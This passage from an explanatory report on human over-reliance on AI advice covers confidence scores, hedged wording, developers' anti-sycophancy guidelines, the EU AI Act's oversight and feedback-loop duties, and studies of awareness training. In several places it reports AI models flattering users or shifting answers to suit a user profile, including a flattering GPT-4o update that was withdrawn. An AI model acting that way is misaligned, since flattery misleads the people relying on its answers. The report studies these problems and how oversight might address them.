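Doubt can lead people to reject correct advice. In the beer-review experiment, 18 of the AI's 25 low-confidence answers were correct. When Bansal and colleagues added highlights to these reviews that supported the opposite answer, people agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. A warning that makes people reject correct and wrong answers equally often only makes them distrust the AI in general.

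In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested whether it helps when an AI system expresses doubt in words. The 404 participants answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

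All of this depends on whether the system's confidence is lower when its answers are wrong. On the deception questions, Xu and colleagues tried 19 ways of calculating GPT-5-mini's confidence, and none separated its right answers from its wrong ones noticeably better than chance. On one set of transcripts, its confidence was high even though it got about 40% of them wrong. Adjusting the scores could make its average confidence match its average accuracy, but would not identify which answers to doubt. People who saw these scores might check the wrong cases.

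Organisations can also use confidence scores to decide who answers, without showing people any advice. On the full set of 952 test questions, Xu and colleagues used the model's answer by default and people's independent answer when the confidence scores favoured it. The best version was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a difference too small for the study to establish. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and confidence scores could not reliably identify those questions. When a question does go to people, this arrangement at least avoids over-reliance, because they answer before seeing any advice.

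### What developers ask of their chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says that its models should not flatter users or always agree with them, that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that models should express uncertainty where appropriate. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

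Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, likewise says that Claude should not be sycophantic. It also says that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest. The test is whether they would, on reflection, endorse relying on it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming and can reasonably leave the work to Claude, but not if they have said they want to improve their own skills.

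Dependence in this sense differs from over-reliance, because a person can consult a chatbot all day and check everything it produces, or use it once and accept a serious mistake. Rules against flattery address errors that begin with the user, like those in the survival exercises. They do less about errors that begin with the model, which might give a false answer even when it isn't flattering the user.

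These documents state aims, which are weak evidence of how a model behaves. The Model Spec included a warning against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI had to withdraw the flattering update to GPT-4o. Some newer models flatter users less in tests. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, a user profile affected Claude 4.6 Opus far less than GPT-4o Mini. But the models differ in size, age and training, so the comparison cannot show what the guidelines contributed.

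To measure the guidelines' effect on over-reliance, researchers would need two versions of a model that differ only in whether the developer trained each one to follow the guidelines. They could then randomly assign each person to one version and record how often people accept their version's right and wrong answers. A less flattering model might be more persuasive when it is wrong, because users have learned that it disagrees with them when there is reason to.

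### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses both over-reliance and feedback loops in systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

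For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This should catch careless mistakes by one reviewer. It offers less protection if both reviewers see the same suggested match before they judge, as with labellers who are shown the same wrong suggestion.

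Article 15 covers systems that continue to learn after they enter use. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system later takes in, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The wording clearly covers a system that updates itself. It is less clear whether it covers one that engineers retrain once a year and release as a new version, although the same errors could circulate.

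None of these duties applies yet, so there is no evidence yet about what they achieve in practice. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for systems in listed high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

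Romeo and Conti cite a legal analysis that concluded the Act does not adequately address automation bias. One weakness is that Article 14 sets no limit on how often reviewers may accept wrong recommendations and doesn't expressly require providers to measure how often this happens. A provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual and running a short training course.

### Whether awareness helps

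One objection to a legal duty concerned with awareness is that knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it. Several experiments support this. Most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed that their AI made mistakes, yet many kept following its wrong advice. In Koyuturk and colleagues' experiment, extra training against sycophancy did not improve people's final rankings. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which giving radiologists positive or negative information about the AI beforehand made no significant difference, and another in which feedback intended to correct people's trust did not help.

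A little knowledge of AI may make people overconfident. In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, described by Romeo and Conti, people with almost no background in AI tended to avoid it, those with moderate knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and those with extensive knowledge relied on it in the most balanced way. The study compared people who already had different levels of knowledge, so it doesn't show that a course would change how anyone relies on AI.

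Making people aware that AI can be wrong can still help. Vicente and Matute's warnings reduced the number of errors that people copied but did not eliminate them. In Kupfer and colleagues' study of staff selection, telling people that the AI could make mistakes led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more made better decisions. Stressing their personal responsibility had no significant effect on checking. A warning about the system may work better because it gives people a reason to look at the evidence again.

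A warning can help only if the person has a way to check the AI's output. A recruiter who doubts an AI's summary of an application can read the application, but a clinician who doubts a prediction that a patient will die in the next month may have nothing to check it against.

Awareness of over-reliance may be more useful to the people who design the work than to those who review cases. A reviewer has to resist each wrong recommendation, often under time pressure. A hospital manager who knows that staff tend to accept wrong AI grades can change the procedure once, for example by hiding the grade until the radiologist has entered a first opinion. The manager can also insert test cases with known answers and count how many wrong grades staff accept and how many correct ones they reject.
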